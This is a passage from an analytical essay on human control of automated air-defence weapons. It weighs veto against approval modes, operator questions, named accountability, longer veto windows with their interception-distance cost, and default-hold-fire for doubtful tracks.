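| Approval | 0.6 | 38 |
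| Approval with questions | 0.1 | 57 |

Questions make each check better, but they lead to more wrong shots under veto because the operator assesses fewer tracks. The number of wrong shots under veto depends on the share of tracks assessed multiplied by the share of mistakes caught, which falls from 0.48 without questions to 0.38 with them. If the questions left time for fewer than 48 tracks, even an operator who caught every mistake among them would do worse than without questions. Under approval, questions always reduce wrong shots here, but they also leave 19 more real threats unengaged.

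A designer could lessen this by asking questions only about doubtful tracks, or by pausing a track's countdown for a few seconds when the operator opens its data. The pause would give operators a reason to open the data, but it would also delay some necessary shots. None of the experiments that compared approval with veto tested either idea.

### Naming the person responsible

A display could also show the name of the person responsible for the next shot, and the system could record what that person did. This would take almost no time. The evidence that it would help is mixed, because students checked automation better when they were held accountable, but airline pilots did not.

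A fair system would record the shots that operators allow as well as those they veto. It would also name the officer who chose automatic fire, as Miller's account of joint responsibility suggests. Otherwise the name on the screen may be that of an operator who had two seconds to act, and the system would make that person a scapegoat without adding any control.

### Longer veto windows

The obvious answer to most of Sharkey's objections is to give operators more time, but there is little direct evidence on how much more they would need. Mitchell and colleagues gave everyone with a veto the same 30 seconds. Salatino and colleagues compared 15 seconds with 4 but did not test a veto.

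The cost in air defence is distance. If a ship waits Δ*t* seconds longer before firing, the interceptor meets the missile closer to the ship by

Δ*r* = Δ*t* / (1/*v* + 1/*u*)

where *v* is the missile's speed and *u* the interceptor's. With an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second, ten more seconds costs 2.3 kilometres against a missile flying at 300 metres per second. Against one flying at 1,000 metres per second, it costs 5 kilometres. A crew that had planned to hit the faster missile 5 kilometres out would be intercepting it at the ship.

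The alternative is to detect the missile sooner. To gain ten seconds, the crew would have to detect the slower missile 3 kilometres further away and the faster one 10 kilometres further away. A ship's own radar can't do this for a missile below its horizon, but an aircraft or another ship might. Earlier detection could therefore give the crew more time to veto without weakening the defence, while a longer countdown in the software would only let the missile come closer.

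### Holding fire by default

The strongest remedy is to replace the veto with approval, so that the weapon does not fire if the operator does nothing. The US Navy normally operates Aegis this way, although crews who run out of time will then leave real threats unengaged. Requiring approval is also easy to get wrong, as Patriot commanders found in 2003 when they tried to prevent automatic fire by keeping their launchers on standby.

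A designer could instead change the default only for doubtful tracks. Suppose the system flags 20 of the 100 tracks as doubtful, and these include 4 of the 5 mistakes. It fires on flagged tracks only if the operator approves, and on the rest unless the operator objects. If the operator still assesses 60% of each group and catches 80% of the mistakes assessed, the system will fire 1.0 wrong shots on average and fail to engage 6.4 real threats. That is 1.6 fewer wrong shots than expected under veto, with 4 threats missed for each wrong shot prevented, compared with 19 if every track needed approval.

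The benefit depends on how well the machine's flags pick out its mistakes. If the flags were random, the 20 tracks would contain 1 mistake and 19 real threats, and the ratio would go back to 19 to 1. Testers could check this before anyone went to sea by running recorded tracks of friendly aircraft and real missiles through the system and counting how many of its mistakes it flagged. The recordings would need to include tracks with broken transponders and poor radar data, since both machines and crews have misidentified such tracks.
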